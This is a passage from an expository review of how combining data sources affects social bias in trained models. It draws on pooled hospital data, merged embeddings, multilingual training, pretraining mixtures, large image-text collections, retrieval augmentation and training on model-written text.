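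Some evidence suggests that real corpora tilt in the same direction. *What's In My Big Data?* measured the average tone of sentences that mention gender, religious and racial groups. Tone was neutral or slightly positive for most terms, but terms containing "black", such as "black man" or "black people", were more negative in every corpus tested. Adding more corpora of this kind would not remove the difference. However, the corpora overlap, so they provide fewer independent observations than their number suggests. A negative tone is also not always hostile. In *The Pile*, the words most distinctively associated with "black" included "criminal" and "scary", but also "unarmed" and "civil", which may come from reports of police shootings and civil rights.

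### Experiments with pooled hospital data

Some of the most detailed evidence on how often pooling does harm comes from medicine. The experiments below used images and patient records, not language. They measured how accurate a system was for different groups, not whether it stereotyped them.

In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) treated four public collections of chest X-rays as four hospitals. They trained networks to detect nine labels, such as pneumonia or "no finding", on images from one hospital or from two combined. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among four groups (patients with and without the label at each of two hospitals). Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though half of the test groups came from that hospital. When they kept the total number of training images the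 same, it fell in 51% of comparisons.

They attribute the losses to source confounding. Pneumonia, for example, appeared in 6.8% of the images from one hospital and 1.3% of those from another, so recognising the hospital helps a network guess the diagnosis. A network could pick the right hospital out of four 73% of the time from a patch of just 8 × 8 pixels. In 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose for patients whom a guess based on the hospital alone would classify correctly, and fell for the others.

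They tested balancing as a remedy, removing images without the disease label from the hospital where the label was rarer until it was equally common in both. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases, but training on the balanced pair outperformed training on a single hospital in only 33 of them. Balancing made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where pooling had not done harm. It also makes the disease more common in the training data as a whole, which by itself tends to make a network diagnose it more often. The improvements therefore can't all be credited to breaking the link between disease and hospital, and the pattern in the 37 cases is better evidence of confounding.

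Schuler and Schuler (2026), in *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data*, found an extreme form of the problem when they pooled 5,814 scans of mouse skulls from 23 studies. A network distinguished mutant from ordinary mice with 87% accuracy, but a rule that used only the study each mouse came from was just as accurate. The network misclassified 4% of ordinary mice as mutants when they came from collections without mutants, and 68% when they came from studies that also supplied mutants. A text classifier could be checked just as simply by predicting the label from the source alone.

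In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied the broader problem that patients at a new hospital may differ in many ways from those the system will serve. They trained three kinds of model to predict which intensive-care patients would die, using records from 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 patients from each for training and 400 for testing. They measured the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. In the simplest model, adding records from hospital 443 raised this probability by 0.08 at hospital 243 but lowered it by 0.01 at hospital 420.

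Their remedy was to add only similar hospitals. To measure similarity, they trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and took its confidence as a measure of how much the hospitals differed. At hospital 199, adding the three most similar hospitals raised the simplest model's score from 0.842 to 0.855, and adding the three least similar lowered it to 0.826.

This remedy did not reliably help the worst-served patients. At hospital 443, adding the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 0.583 to 0.833, but at hospital 199 it lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples explain the drop at hospital 199. About 2% of its patients were Black, which would mean only about seven in a test set of 400.

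*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) followed up on the same 12 hospitals, focusing on racial groups. Adding data from the best available hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2% on average, while adding data from the worst lowered it by 4.1%. Hospitals with more patients from the group, a higher proportion of them, or patients more like those in the test were not reliably more helpful.

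Whether a model predicted the group's overall death rate correctly was the better guide. This is partly true by definition, since a model that gets the total deaths wrong must also make individual errors. The study recommends combining careful selection of hospitals with calibration, which adjusts a model's predicted risks to match observed death rates. Its figures support this for white patients but not for Black patients. With calibration, the best added hospital raised accuracy for Black patients by only 3.4% and the worst lowered it by 5.9%, although the margins of error overlap with those for the uncalibrated models.

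### When to expect each result

A developer can check most of the relevant conditions before training.

| Condition | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Each group has the same share of the text in every source | The pooled gap is the weighted average of the source gaps |
| The shares are equal and the sources lean in opposite directions | The biases partly or fully cancel |
| Both the group shares and the label rates vary with the source | A gap can appear, grow, shrink or reverse |
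| All the sources lean the same way to a similar degree | The gap stays about the same size but becomes more consistent |
| A system treats overlapping sources as independent evidence | Its confidence in a shared bias multiplies |

Several of these conditions can hold at once. Collections of web pages overlap and probably share many stereotypes, so combining them should mostly make those stereotypes more consistent. Adding a specialised source, such as court records or medical notes, carries more risk of confounding, because it may mention some groups unusually often and in an unusual tone. A developer needs separate counts for each group in each source to detect confounding, because the pooled totals don't show whether a bias came from confounding or was already in the sources.

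## Experiments that combined text sources

Few experiments on language directly test whether biases compound, by comparing a combination of sources with each source alone on equal amounts of text. The closest experiment used models trained on two pretraining corpora mixed in different proportions. Other researchers have merged trained word vectors, added languages, enlarged a corpus or supplied documents to a trained model. These experiments are less useful for explaining why a combination is more or less biased than its parts, but they cover more of what developers do in practice.

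### Merging finished embeddings

A developer with several ready-made word embeddings can merge them into one, called a meta-embedding, to cover more words and represent them more accurately. Kaneko, Bollegala and Okazaki (2022), in *Gender Bias in Meta-Embeddings*, tested whether merging adds gender bias. Their four sources were word2vec vectors from Google News, GloVe vectors from Common Crawl, and fastText vectors from Common Crawl and from Wikipedia. They merged every combination of two, three and four sources using five methods. Averaging takes the mean of a word's vectors, number by number, and concatenation joins them end to end. Two linear methods map the sources into a shared space, one using the same map for all words and the other placing each word in relation to its neighbours. The fifth method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and rebuild it.

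The team measured bias in three ways. The first was the average size of the WEAT effect in three gender tests. The second was the correlation between words' gender leanings in the embedding and their leanings in a network of people's word associations. The third, SemBias, finds which of several word pairs has the relationship closest in direction to "he–she" in the embedding. It counts how often that pair is a stereotyped one such as "manager–secretary" or an unrelated one such as "jazz–blues", instead of a correct one such as "hero–heroine".

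| | WEAT | Word associations | SemBias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the four sources | 1.22 | 0.52 | 15.6 |
| Most biased source on each measure | 1.31 | 0.58 | 17.0 |
| All four merged by averaging | 1.46 | 0.53 | 18.0 |
| Concatenation | 1.33 | 0.58 | 16.6 |
| Linear, one map for all words | 1.31 | 0.52 | 16.8 |
| Linear, by neighbours | 1.39 | 0.56 | 30.0 |
| Autoencoder | 1.28 | 0.53 | 11.1 |

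With averaging, the WEAT score rose with each added source, from 1.22 with one source to 1.32 with two, 1.38 with three and 1.46 with four. The word-association score barely changed (0.52, 0.51, 0.53 and 0.53).

Kaneko and colleagues conclude that merging amplifies bias. Of the 15 scores for the merged embeddings, 13 are above the average of the sources, which mostly supports compounding in the weak sense. Only five are above the most biased source, as the strong sense requires. On SemBias, the autoencoder's result was lower than even the least biased source's, at 13.2%.

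Averaging may have raised the WEAT scores by reducing noise in the vectors, without widening the gap between the two lists of words. The paper doesn't report the raw gap, so its figures can't confirm this or rule it out. But less noise should also have raised the word-association score, which is a correlation, and that score barely rose under averaging.

The 30.0% for the neighbour method is harder to explain away, although SemBias uses only 20 stereotyped pairs and 22 gendered ones, so a few words can change the score a lot. Gonen and Goldberg showed that words with the same stereotype tend to be neighbours. A method that places words by their neighbours may strengthen that pattern, but nobody has tested this explanation.

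The paper also proves that averaging can bring back bias that hard debiasing has removed. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gender directions of two embeddings, and let d₁ and d₂ be the vectors for "nurse" after hard debiasing, so that d₁ · g₁ = 0 and d₂ · g₂ = 0. In the merged embedding, the gender direction combines g₁ and g₂ in the same way as the word vectors. With concatenation, the gender component of "nurse" is proportional to

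d₁ · g₁ + d₂ · g₂ = 0,

so the word stays neutral. With averaging, it is proportional to

(d₁ + d₂) · (g₁ + g₂) = d₁ · g₁ + d₂ · g₂ + d₁ · g₂ + d₂ · g₁ = d₁ · g₂ + d₂ · g₁.

The last two terms can be nonzero, because hard debiasing made each vector neutral only in its own space. For example, if g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (0, 1), d₁ = (0, 1) and d₂ = (1, 0), each version of "nurse" is neutral. But the word vectors and the gender directions both sum to (1, 1), so the merged "nurse" points exactly along the merged gender direction.

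Using only two dimensions exaggerates the problem. If the directions of two 300-dimensional embeddings were unrelated, the returning component would typically have a cosine of about 0.03 with the gender direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured an average of 0.08 for occupations before debiasing. The returning component would also be as likely to shift "nurse" toward male as toward female. The proof therefore shows that neutrality can be lost, but not that the old stereotype returns.

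In the experiments, merging debiased sources undid a small part of the debiasing. Hard debiasing lowered the average SemBias score of the single sources from 15.6% to 7.7%. Merging the debiased sources raised it to 9.7%, averaged over the five methods, and debiasing the result again lowered it only to 9.1%. Merging did not raise WEAT scores.

Merging can also reduce bias. The team debiased the same embedding by three methods (hard debiasing, iterative null-space projection and one based on dictionary definitions) and merged the three versions. For word2vec, the WEAT score was 1.31 originally, 1.08 on average after a single method and 0.98 after merging. For all four sources and on all three measures, the merged version scored lower than the average of the three debiased versions, possibly because each method leaves different traces of gender, which partly cancel when merged.

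### Adding languages

Sentiment analysis rates how positive a text is, and most languages have few labelled examples to learn it from. Developers often get around this with cross-lingual transfer, in which they pretrain a model on many languages, fine-tune it on English examples and then use it in, say, Japanese. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez (2023), in *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis*, tested whether this imports bias. They compared three kinds of BERT-based model in Japanese, Chinese, Spanish, German and English.

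| Model | Languages in pretraining | Reviews used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | The target language | 200,000 in the target language |
| Multilingual pretraining only | Many | The same 200,000 |
| Cross-lingual | Many | About 2.2 million in English |

Any difference between the first two kinds of model comes from pretraining, and any difference between the last two comes from the reviews. Each model rated the sentences in pairs such as "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating" on a scale from 1 to 5. The bias score is the average rating for the privileged group minus the average for the other group. A score of 0.12 would mean, for example, that 12 in every 100 reviews are rated one point lower because they mention a minority.

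The cross-lingual models were generally at least as biased as the monolingual ones. Bias increased most in German sentences about immigrant groups, which the model with multilingual pretraining often gave the lowest possible rating. Fine-tuning on English reviews reduced this bias but left it above the monolingual level. In Japanese, the monolingual model had almost no gender bias, while both multilingual ones rated sentences about men lower. On average, neither racial nor anti-immigrant bias disadvantaged the privileged group in any language.

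Multilingual pretraining caused most of the increase overall, but the English reviews caused the change in Chinese gender bias and Spanish anti-immigrant bias. The exception was gender bias in Spanish and German, which was lower in multilingual models than in monolingual ones. The team had predicted this because Spanish and German mark gender in articles and adjectives, which strengthens the gender signal in a model's representations. Adding other languages to pretraining should weaken that signal in Spanish and German and strengthen it in English, Chinese and Japanese. Gender bias moved in the predicted direction in all five languages, much as it would if the model averaged a strong signal with a weak one.

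These results don't fit either sense of compounding, because nobody can score an English-only model on Japanese sentences to calculate the average of the sources. Besides covering more languages, the multilingual model divides a similar number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) among them and breaks words into pieces differently from the other models. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether stereotypes crossed from one language to another or something else about multilingual training raised the bias.

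Levy, John and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Biases and the Impact of Multilingual Training across Multiple Languages*, controlled pretraining more closely. They trained BERT models from scratch, some on Wikipedia articles in a single language (English, Spanish, Chinese, Italian or Hebrew) and others on all five, with the same number of articles in each language. They gave the models sentences that differed only in the group mentioned. They measured bias as the standard deviation, across racial, religious or national groups, of the probability that the model assigned to positive sentiment.

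The results include 30 comparisons, one for each language and type of group, with separate sentences about men and women. Pretraining on all five languages raised the bias score in 14, lowered it in 15 and left it unchanged in one. On this evidence, adding languages to pretraining has no general effect on bias.

Pooling the fine-tuning data had a much clearer effect. The team fine-tuned one multilingual model on labelled examples from either one language or all five. The version fine-tuned on all five scored higher in 26 of the 30 comparisons. For Chinese sentences about women of different religions, the score doubled from 0.052 to 0.104. The exceptions were the scores for race in English and Italian.

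However, the pooled examples differed in more than language. The English, Spanish and Chinese examples were Amazon reviews, the Hebrew ones were comments on politicians' Facebook pages, and the Italian ones were tweets and hotel reviews. When Levy and colleagues pooled only the Amazon reviews, the model's predictions changed much less. Mixing kinds of text may have changed the predictions more than mixing languages did, which would be consistent with source confounding. They did not count how often each source mentions each group, so their results can't confirm source confounding. The pooled set was also larger than any single-language set.

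The two studies differ on which stage of training matters. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared published models whose pretraining text differed in many ways, so the second study, which trained new models on equal numbers of Wikipedia articles, is the better test of pretraining. But the studies used different bias scores and had only three languages in common. The second study also did not test German sentences about immigrants, for which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found their largest increase.

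Sources in one language can also differ by country. Florez (2019), in *On the Unintended Social Bias of Training Language Generation Models*, collected up to 20,000 newspaper articles each from Chile, Peru and Mexico and trained networks to generate news text. The amplification score measured how much the closeness of words such as "scientist" to "man" rather than "woman" changed between training and testing. The basic network scored +0.18 with all three countries pooled, +0.25 when it went from Peruvian to Mexican articles and +0.21 for the reverse. A more advanced network scored higher in each case (+0.25, +0.32 and +0.29, respectively).

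Pooling looks like the better choice here, but the comparison is weak. The pooled network had more text to learn from, and training on one country's text and testing on another's adds a mismatch that pooling avoids. Florez gives no score for a network trained and tested on text from the same country, so the experiment has no single-source baseline. A low amplification score also doesn't rule out a strong inherited bias.

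### Mixing pretraining corpora

The closest thing to a direct test is in the large study by Yahia and colleagues, which covers more than 780 saved versions of models from every stage of training. It includes 25 models that differ only in their data recipe, each with about a billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. Five of the recipes use two corpora in different proportions. One is a version of Dolma, the corpus in which Thaler and colleagues counted gendered words, and the other is DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages.

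The team scored each model on two sets of sentence pairs, StereoSet (2,106 examples) and CrowS-Pairs (1,677). The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher length-adjusted probability. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Share of DCLM-Baseline | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (all Dolma) | 60.97 (58.89–63.05) | 56.17 (53.79–58.53) |
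| 25% | 61.82 (59.75–63.89) | 57.66 (55.28–60.01) |
| 50% | 61.40 (59.32–63.47) | 58.56 (56.18–60.89) |
| 75% | 63.49 (61.43–65.54) | 58.62 (56.24–60.95) |
| 100% | 61.92 (59.85–63.99) | 59.15 (56.78–61.48) |

On StereoSet, the mixture with 75% DCLM-Baseline scored higher than either corpus alone, which would be compounding in the strong sense if the difference is real. But the mixture scored only 1.57 points higher than the more biased corpus, or about 33 of the 2,106 examples, and all five confidence intervals overlap.

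Those intervals account for the choice of test sentences but not for randomness in training, which Yahia and colleagues could not measure because they trained only one model on each mixture. The StereoSet scores of the ten copies of Pythia 410M, a model less than half the size, had a standard deviation of 0.84 points. If the larger models vary as much, the difference between two of them would have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points from chance alone, so a gap of 1.57 points would not be unusual. That gap is also the largest of six results, since the team tested three mixtures on two sets of sentences.

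On CrowS-Pairs, the score rises steadily with the share of DCLM-Baseline, with no such peak. Every mixture scores between the two corpora, as averaging predicts. In five of the six cases, the mixture scores above the weighted average, but usually by less than a point. There may therefore be a small amount of compounding in the weak sense, but detecting it would require several copies of each model.

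Removing a source from Dolma had equally small effects. The table shows the change in the overall scores, in percentage points.

| Removed from Dolma | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | +0.62 | +0.90 |
| Program code and mathematics | +0.62 | +0.30 |
| Reddit | −0.57 | +0.12 |
| FLAN (a collection of tasks with answers) | +0.43 | −0.89 |

Removing Reddit, which many people would expect to carry the most prejudice, brought the gender scores closer to 50% in both sets of sentences but moved the race scores in opposite directions. All four removals raised the CrowS-Pairs score for physical appearance and the StereoSet score for religion. These two categories are too small to show which source a stereotype came from. They have only 72 and 79 examples, so one changed answer moves the score by more than a percentage point, and the appearance score varied widely between the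 copies of Pythia.

Filtering documents within a corpus sometimes changed bias scores more than mixing corpora did. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a quality classifier ranked highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points in one web corpus, Falcon+CC, and lowered it by 1.85 in DCLM-Baseline. The StereoSet score rose by 2.00 and 1.00 points, respectively. The largest change came from a different classifier, FineWeb-Edu, which identifies educational text. Keeping only the top 3% of DCLM-Baseline by this classifier lowered the CrowS-Pairs score from 59.15 to 52.00, the lowest of all 25 recipes, and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The StereoSet score fell by about two points.

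Across all 25 recipes, scores had a standard deviation of 1.14 points on StereoSet and 1.77 on CrowS-Pairs. Across the ten copies of Pythia, the standard deviations were 0.84 and 1.21. If chance affects the larger models equally, it accounts for about half of the variance between recipes. The recipes likely differ so little in part because most of the corpora come from the web and share many of the same stereotypes.

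### When the bias appears and whether it lasts

Yahia and colleagues also followed individual models through training. In the smallest OLMo 2 model, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46.1% before training to 54.9% after 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of pretraining. It reached 58.1% after 130,000 steps and 59.7% at the end of pretraining. The score rose as the model got better at predicting the last word of a passage, with a correlation of 0.90 across the saved versions. The team infers that a model learns stereotypes along with the rest of the language.

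The score of 46.1% also shows a weakness of the test. An untrained model has no information about any group, so an ideal test would give it 50%. In CrowS-Pairs, the untrained model scored the stereotyped sentence higher in 57% of the pairs about gender but only 21% of those about religion. This is probably because a model with random parameters gives every piece of text about the same probability, so the result depends on how many pieces each sentence breaks into. By the end of pretraining, the religion score had about doubled, to 43%. Compared with 50%, that suggests a slight lean against stereotypes, even though training had moved the model a long way towards them. It is therefore safer to compare models on the same sentences than to compare any one score with 50%.

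Later training changed the overall score very little. It was 59.7% at the end of pretraining, 59.1% after fine-tuning, 59.9% after preference training and 59.7% in the finished assistant. Individual categories changed somewhat more, with the nationality score rising from 53% to 58% and the race score falling from 59% to 56%.

The team compared base models and assistants from the OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families to see whether post-training had changed how the models produce their preferences. They added random noise to the model's internal representation of the group named in a sentence, such as "Italy", which disrupts the preference for one ending over the other. They then restored the original values at one word and one layer at a time, and recorded how much of the preference returned. The same words and layers mattered before and after post-training. Values copied from the base model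 into the assistant, or the reverse, restored the preference about as well as the model's own values.

Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training greatly increased the number of female characters in a later Olmo model's stories, but the order of the occupations stayed the same there too. Post-training can change how often women appear while preserving the associations that sentence pairs measure.

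Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to take place during pretraining, but their results don't establish this. The post-training they studied was meant to make the models more useful, and its failure to remove stereotypes doesn't show that post-training designed to remove them would also fail. However, if most of the bias is in place after the first few per cent of pretraining, a developer who changes the mixture only in later stages shouldn't expect to remove it.

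### Larger collections

Adding sources usually makes a corpus larger, and developers sometimes assume that errors and prejudices average out in a large enough corpus. Comparing LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, a larger dataset from the same family, is one way to test this assumption. LAION-2B-en has about 2 billion image–text pairs with English captions.

In *Into the LAION's Den*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) tested 3.2 million captions from the smaller collection and 12.8 million from the larger with a program that detects hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. They counted a caption if the program gave any of the three a probability above one half. The rate was 0.298% in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger, an increase of about 15%. The paper's headline figure is a more cautious 12%, which compares the upper end of the first estimate's margin of error with the lower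 end of the second's. Across the full collections, the number of such captions grew from about 1.2 million to about 8 million.

The higher rate may have come from looser filtering rather than from the collection's size. The creators of the larger collection lowered the minimum similarity score between captions and images from 0.3 to 0.28, which let in captions that matched their images less closely. Birhane and colleagues suggest this as one explanation and add that the creators may also have drawn on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl. If the detection program was equally accurate on both collections, the result still refutes the idea that more data automatically dilutes hateful text.

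*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an audit of the same two collections, reported that racist labelling by the trained models grew worse with the size of the collection, particularly for Black men. *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) tested a broader set of 14 CLIP-type models on standard photographs of faces and found that the effect depended on model size. In the larger models, moving from 400 million to 2 billion pairs raised the probability of the label "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller models, the same change lowered it by 20% and 47%, respectively.

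A photograph of a face contains no evidence of a crime, so a difference between groups on this label is a bias. The same additional data strengthened this bias in one set of models and weakened it in another, so auditing the data alone isn't enough to predict the result. Larger models may be able to learn rarer associations from the added captions, though the audits did not isolate the cause. Girrbach and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison in which moving to 2 billion pairs doubled gender skew in OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and significantly increased race skew.

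More data can also make a model's prejudices more like people's. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, studied the habit of judging someone's character from their face. The larger a CLIP model's training set, the more closely the pattern of its judgements matched that of people. A bias shared by all the sources would produce this result. All of these models learned from images as well as text, so the effects may differ in size in language models.

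### Adding documents after training

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for relevant documents and read them along with the question before answering. This combines the bias of the model with that of the documents. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) measured the effect by asking models questions with and without documents from a stereotyped collection.

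Some questions were ambiguous, meaning the passage did not contain the answer, and others had a clear answer. A positive score means the model leaned towards the stereotype, and a negative score means it leaned against it. The results below are for two types of bias that the documents did not cover.

| Model and type of bias | Ambiguous, no documents | Ambiguous, with documents | Clear, no documents | Clear, with documents |
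|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, sexual orientation | 6.71 | 7.06 | −2.31 | −1.62 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, physical appearance | 26.33 | 30.07 | 12.94 | 14.21 |
| Qwen-7B, sexual orientation | 5.21 | 5.21 | −6.71 | −1.15 |
| Qwen-7B, physical appearance | 10.79 | 23.54 | −0.25 | 2.92 |

Seven of the eight scores moved in the stereotyped direction and one stayed the same. Most of the changes were small, but Qwen-7B's score on ambiguous questions about physical appearance more than doubled. Its score on clear questions about sexual orientation moved closer to zero, so a move in the stereotyped direction can also be a move toward equal treatment.

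The experiment can't show whether the two biases add up or multiply, because the documents have no score of their own on this scale. Both models are also well behind current ones, and a collection chosen for its stereotypes is a harsher test than an ordinary web search. The result is still useful because the documents concerned other kinds of stereotype. They may have made the models more likely to guess about people in general when the right answer was that the passage didn't give enough information. If so, a developer who screens documents only for prejudice against the group in the question will miss part of the effect.

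## Training on text that models wrote

People publish text that language models wrote, web crawlers collect it along with other text, and developers train new models on the mixture. If the first model was more biased than its training text, the added bias passes into the next corpus, and the next model may add more. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that in August 2026 about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that a model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022.

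### Replacing human text or adding to it

In model collapse, models trained on earlier models' output gradually become worse at representing human text, usually starting with its rarer parts. Researchers disagree on the details of the definition. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers.

The most alarming results come from experiments in which researchers discard the human text after the first round and train each model only on its predecessor's output. In mathematical versions of this set-up, errors on human data grow without limit. If model-written text instead accumulates alongside human text, the errors level off. Accumulation is the more realistic assumption, since human text stays on the web after a model is trained on it.

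Schaeffer and colleagues still expect some rare text to disappear, and they note that the harm often falls on particular groups. Even a model that copies every frequency correctly on average can lose rare text by chance. Suppose a dialect phrase appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and the model writes 1,000 new documents to replace the old ones. The chance that none of the new documents contains the phrase is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. In that case, a later model trained only on the new documents can't learn it. If the developer keeps the old documents in the training data, the phrase survives, though its share may shrink.

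Researchers disagree about how much mixing in model-written text harms a model's general quality. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which a model can stop improving when as little as 0.1% of its training data is model-written. But *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), a large-scale study of a single round of training, found that including such text does not necessarily make a model worse at predicting held-out text, although textbook-style synthetic text did produce some of the patterns of collapse. We can infer little about social bias from either result, because bias can grow even in a model that predicts text well.

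### When the loop keeps bias stable

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) worked out a condition under which bias stays within limits. In their loop, a developer first trains a model on human examples. In each later round, the developer adds m new human examples and k examples labelled or completed by the latest model, then trains a new model on all the data collected so far.

One illustration uses photographs of female healthcare workers, two thirds of them nurses and one third doctors, with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A model that always gives the likelier answer labels them all "nurse", exaggerating the majority as it does with pronouns. When the model's outputs are fed back into training, those labels enter the next dataset. Sampling labels in proportion to their probabilities preserves the dataset's original proportions, but does not remove the bias people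 put there.

Let δ be the most by which the bias of a model's output differs, on average, from the bias of its training data. If δ does not grow as the dataset grows, then in every round

|bias of the model's output − bias of the human data| ≤ ((m + k) ÷ m) × δ.

The limit follows from a balance between the two kinds of new data. Suppose the training data are already D points more biased than human data, and each model adds another δ. New human examples have an excess of 0 and new model examples an excess of D + δ. The drift stops when their average equals D:

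k(D + δ) ÷ (m + k) = D, so D = kδ ÷ m.

The model trained on these data adds its own δ, which brings the total to (m + k)δ ÷ m.

Suppose people write "he" for an occupation 60% of the time, and every model writes it 2 percentage points more often than it appears in the model's training text. The corpus starts with 20,000 human texts and gains 5,000 texts each round. The table shows how many percentage points each model is above the human rate. In the last column, the developer replaces the whole corpus with model-written text every round.

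| Round | Half of new text from models | 80% of new text from models | Corpus replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 22.0 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 40.0 (always "he") |
| Limit | 4.0 | 10.0 | 40.0 (always "he") |

The bias grows because each new model adds δ to the bias it learned. Mixing human and model-written text does not cause the growth, since the mixture's bias is an average of the two. If δ were 0, every figure in the table would be 0. Decoding settings that favour the most likely words, such as a low temperature, therefore matter more when models are trained in a loop than in a single model.

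Taori and Hashimoto tested the condition on the imSitu photographs, using activities in which 60–80% of the people were women. Overall, about 70% of the people were women, but the first model labelled 90% as women. With an error that large, the formula allows any share up to 100%. After 16 rounds, the share labelled as women was 97% when models labelled four fifths of the new images, and 95% when they labelled half. In activities with a male majority, the male share rose.

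They also had GPT-2, an early language model, complete sentences for 13 rounds, with models writing 80% of the new text. When it sampled from all but the least likely words, the average number of quotation marks in a completion, a sign of repetitive text, rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. When it searched for the most probable completion, the number rose from 2.5 to 5.7, beyond the limit they had estimated from the first model's error. Toxic language did not increase under either method. With the search, it fell from 14.5% of completions to 11.5%. The rate in the human sentences was 23%, so repeated training on model output can also move toxicity further below the human level. The text experiments did not measure bias against any group.

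### The fairness collapse study

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, did measure it. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 short, human-written online biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset, with equal numbers for each of 28 professions. The model then wrote a new set of biographies in one of two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of each human biography, so about half of the resulting text was its own. In few-shot generation, it wrote whole biographies from a prompt containing three human examples.

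They trained on the new set, discarded it, generated another and repeated this for five rounds. In the recursive version, they kept training the same model. In the iterative version, they trained a fresh copy of the starting model each round, so only the text carried over.

To measure bias, the team gave each model human-written biographies and had it choose between the right profession and a related one, such as nurse and physician. The overall score is the square root of the average squared equal-opportunity gap across the 28 professions. The table shows this score in percentage points for the recursive version, along with accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. As a control, they kept training a model on the original human biographies.

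| Rounds after first human training | Gap: seeded | Gap: few-shot | Gap: human only | MMLU: seeded | MMLU: few-shot | MMLU: human only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 13.18 | 42.14 | 42.14 | 42.14 |
| 1 | 15.84 | 16.36 | 12.57 | 41.97 | 40.55 | 40.31 |
| 2 | 15.37 | 18.82 | 11.31 | 39.54 | 38.80 | 38.19 |
| 3 | 15.90 | 15.64 | 12.44 | 35.54 | 29.23 | 36.29 |
| 4 | 20.37 | 13.93 | 12.57 | 33.82 | 26.85 | 34.57 |
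| 5 | 19.38 | 13.45 | | 32.08 | 24.63 | |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness degrades before the usual signs of model collapse appear. Their main evidence is that, in the seeded setting, the gap widened while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, improved from 16.07 to 10.55. But they calculated perplexity on each round's own training text, so the improvement shows that the model was getting better at predicting its own kind of writing, which doesn't rule out collapse.

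The order of events is also less clear than they suggest. In the first seeded round, the gap rose by 2.7 points while general knowledge hardly changed, which fits the claim. The gap then stayed level for two rounds while the knowledge score dropped by more than six points. Only after that did the gap jump to 20.37.

In the control, which used only human-written biographies, general knowledge scores fell almost as far as they did with seeded biographies (to 34.57, against 33.82, after four rounds), so most of that loss probably came from repeated training on one narrow kind of text. The gap did not widen in the control, however, so model-written text seems to have widened it in the seeded runs.

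In the few-shot setting, the gap rose to 18.82 and then fell almost to where it began. By then the model did no better than guessing on general knowledge, and its accuracy at identifying professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. The narrower gap may not be an improvement, because a gap can narrow when a model becomes worse for everyone. Other measures of gender bias also moved in different directions. The share of CrowS-Pairs sentences in which the seeded model preferred the stereotype fluctuated and ended slightly lower, going from 57.8% to 55.6%. The score on SoFA, which measures how much the probability of a stereotype varies with the gendered term attached to it, doubled from 0.509 to 1.020.

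Most of the overall gap comes from a few professions. After five seeded rounds, attorneys, nurses and pastors accounted for 57% of the squared total. The model recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female ones, up from 20 points, and female nurses 43 points more often than male ones, up from 9. Both gaps widened in the direction of the stereotype. But the gap for physicians went from 5 to 44 to 12 points in three successive rounds, which looks more like noise than a trend. The study gives no margins of error.

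The iterative version gives better evidence that bias can grow without a general decline. After five rounds, the gap was 17.92 in the seeded setting and 18.90 in the few-shot setting, with knowledge scores of 39.14 and 37.31. In the seeded setting, however, the gap had already reached 17.51 after one round, so most of the harm came from the first round of training on model-written text and later rounds added little.

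### Larger models and mixed text

In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on a mix of human biographies and its own text. The model wrote half the text in each round, from prompts that did not mention gender. Over several rounds, the salaries it recommended rose for men and fell for women. Llama had written more biographies of women than of men in most of the professions, including software engineering, so counting the women in the corpus would not have revealed the problem.

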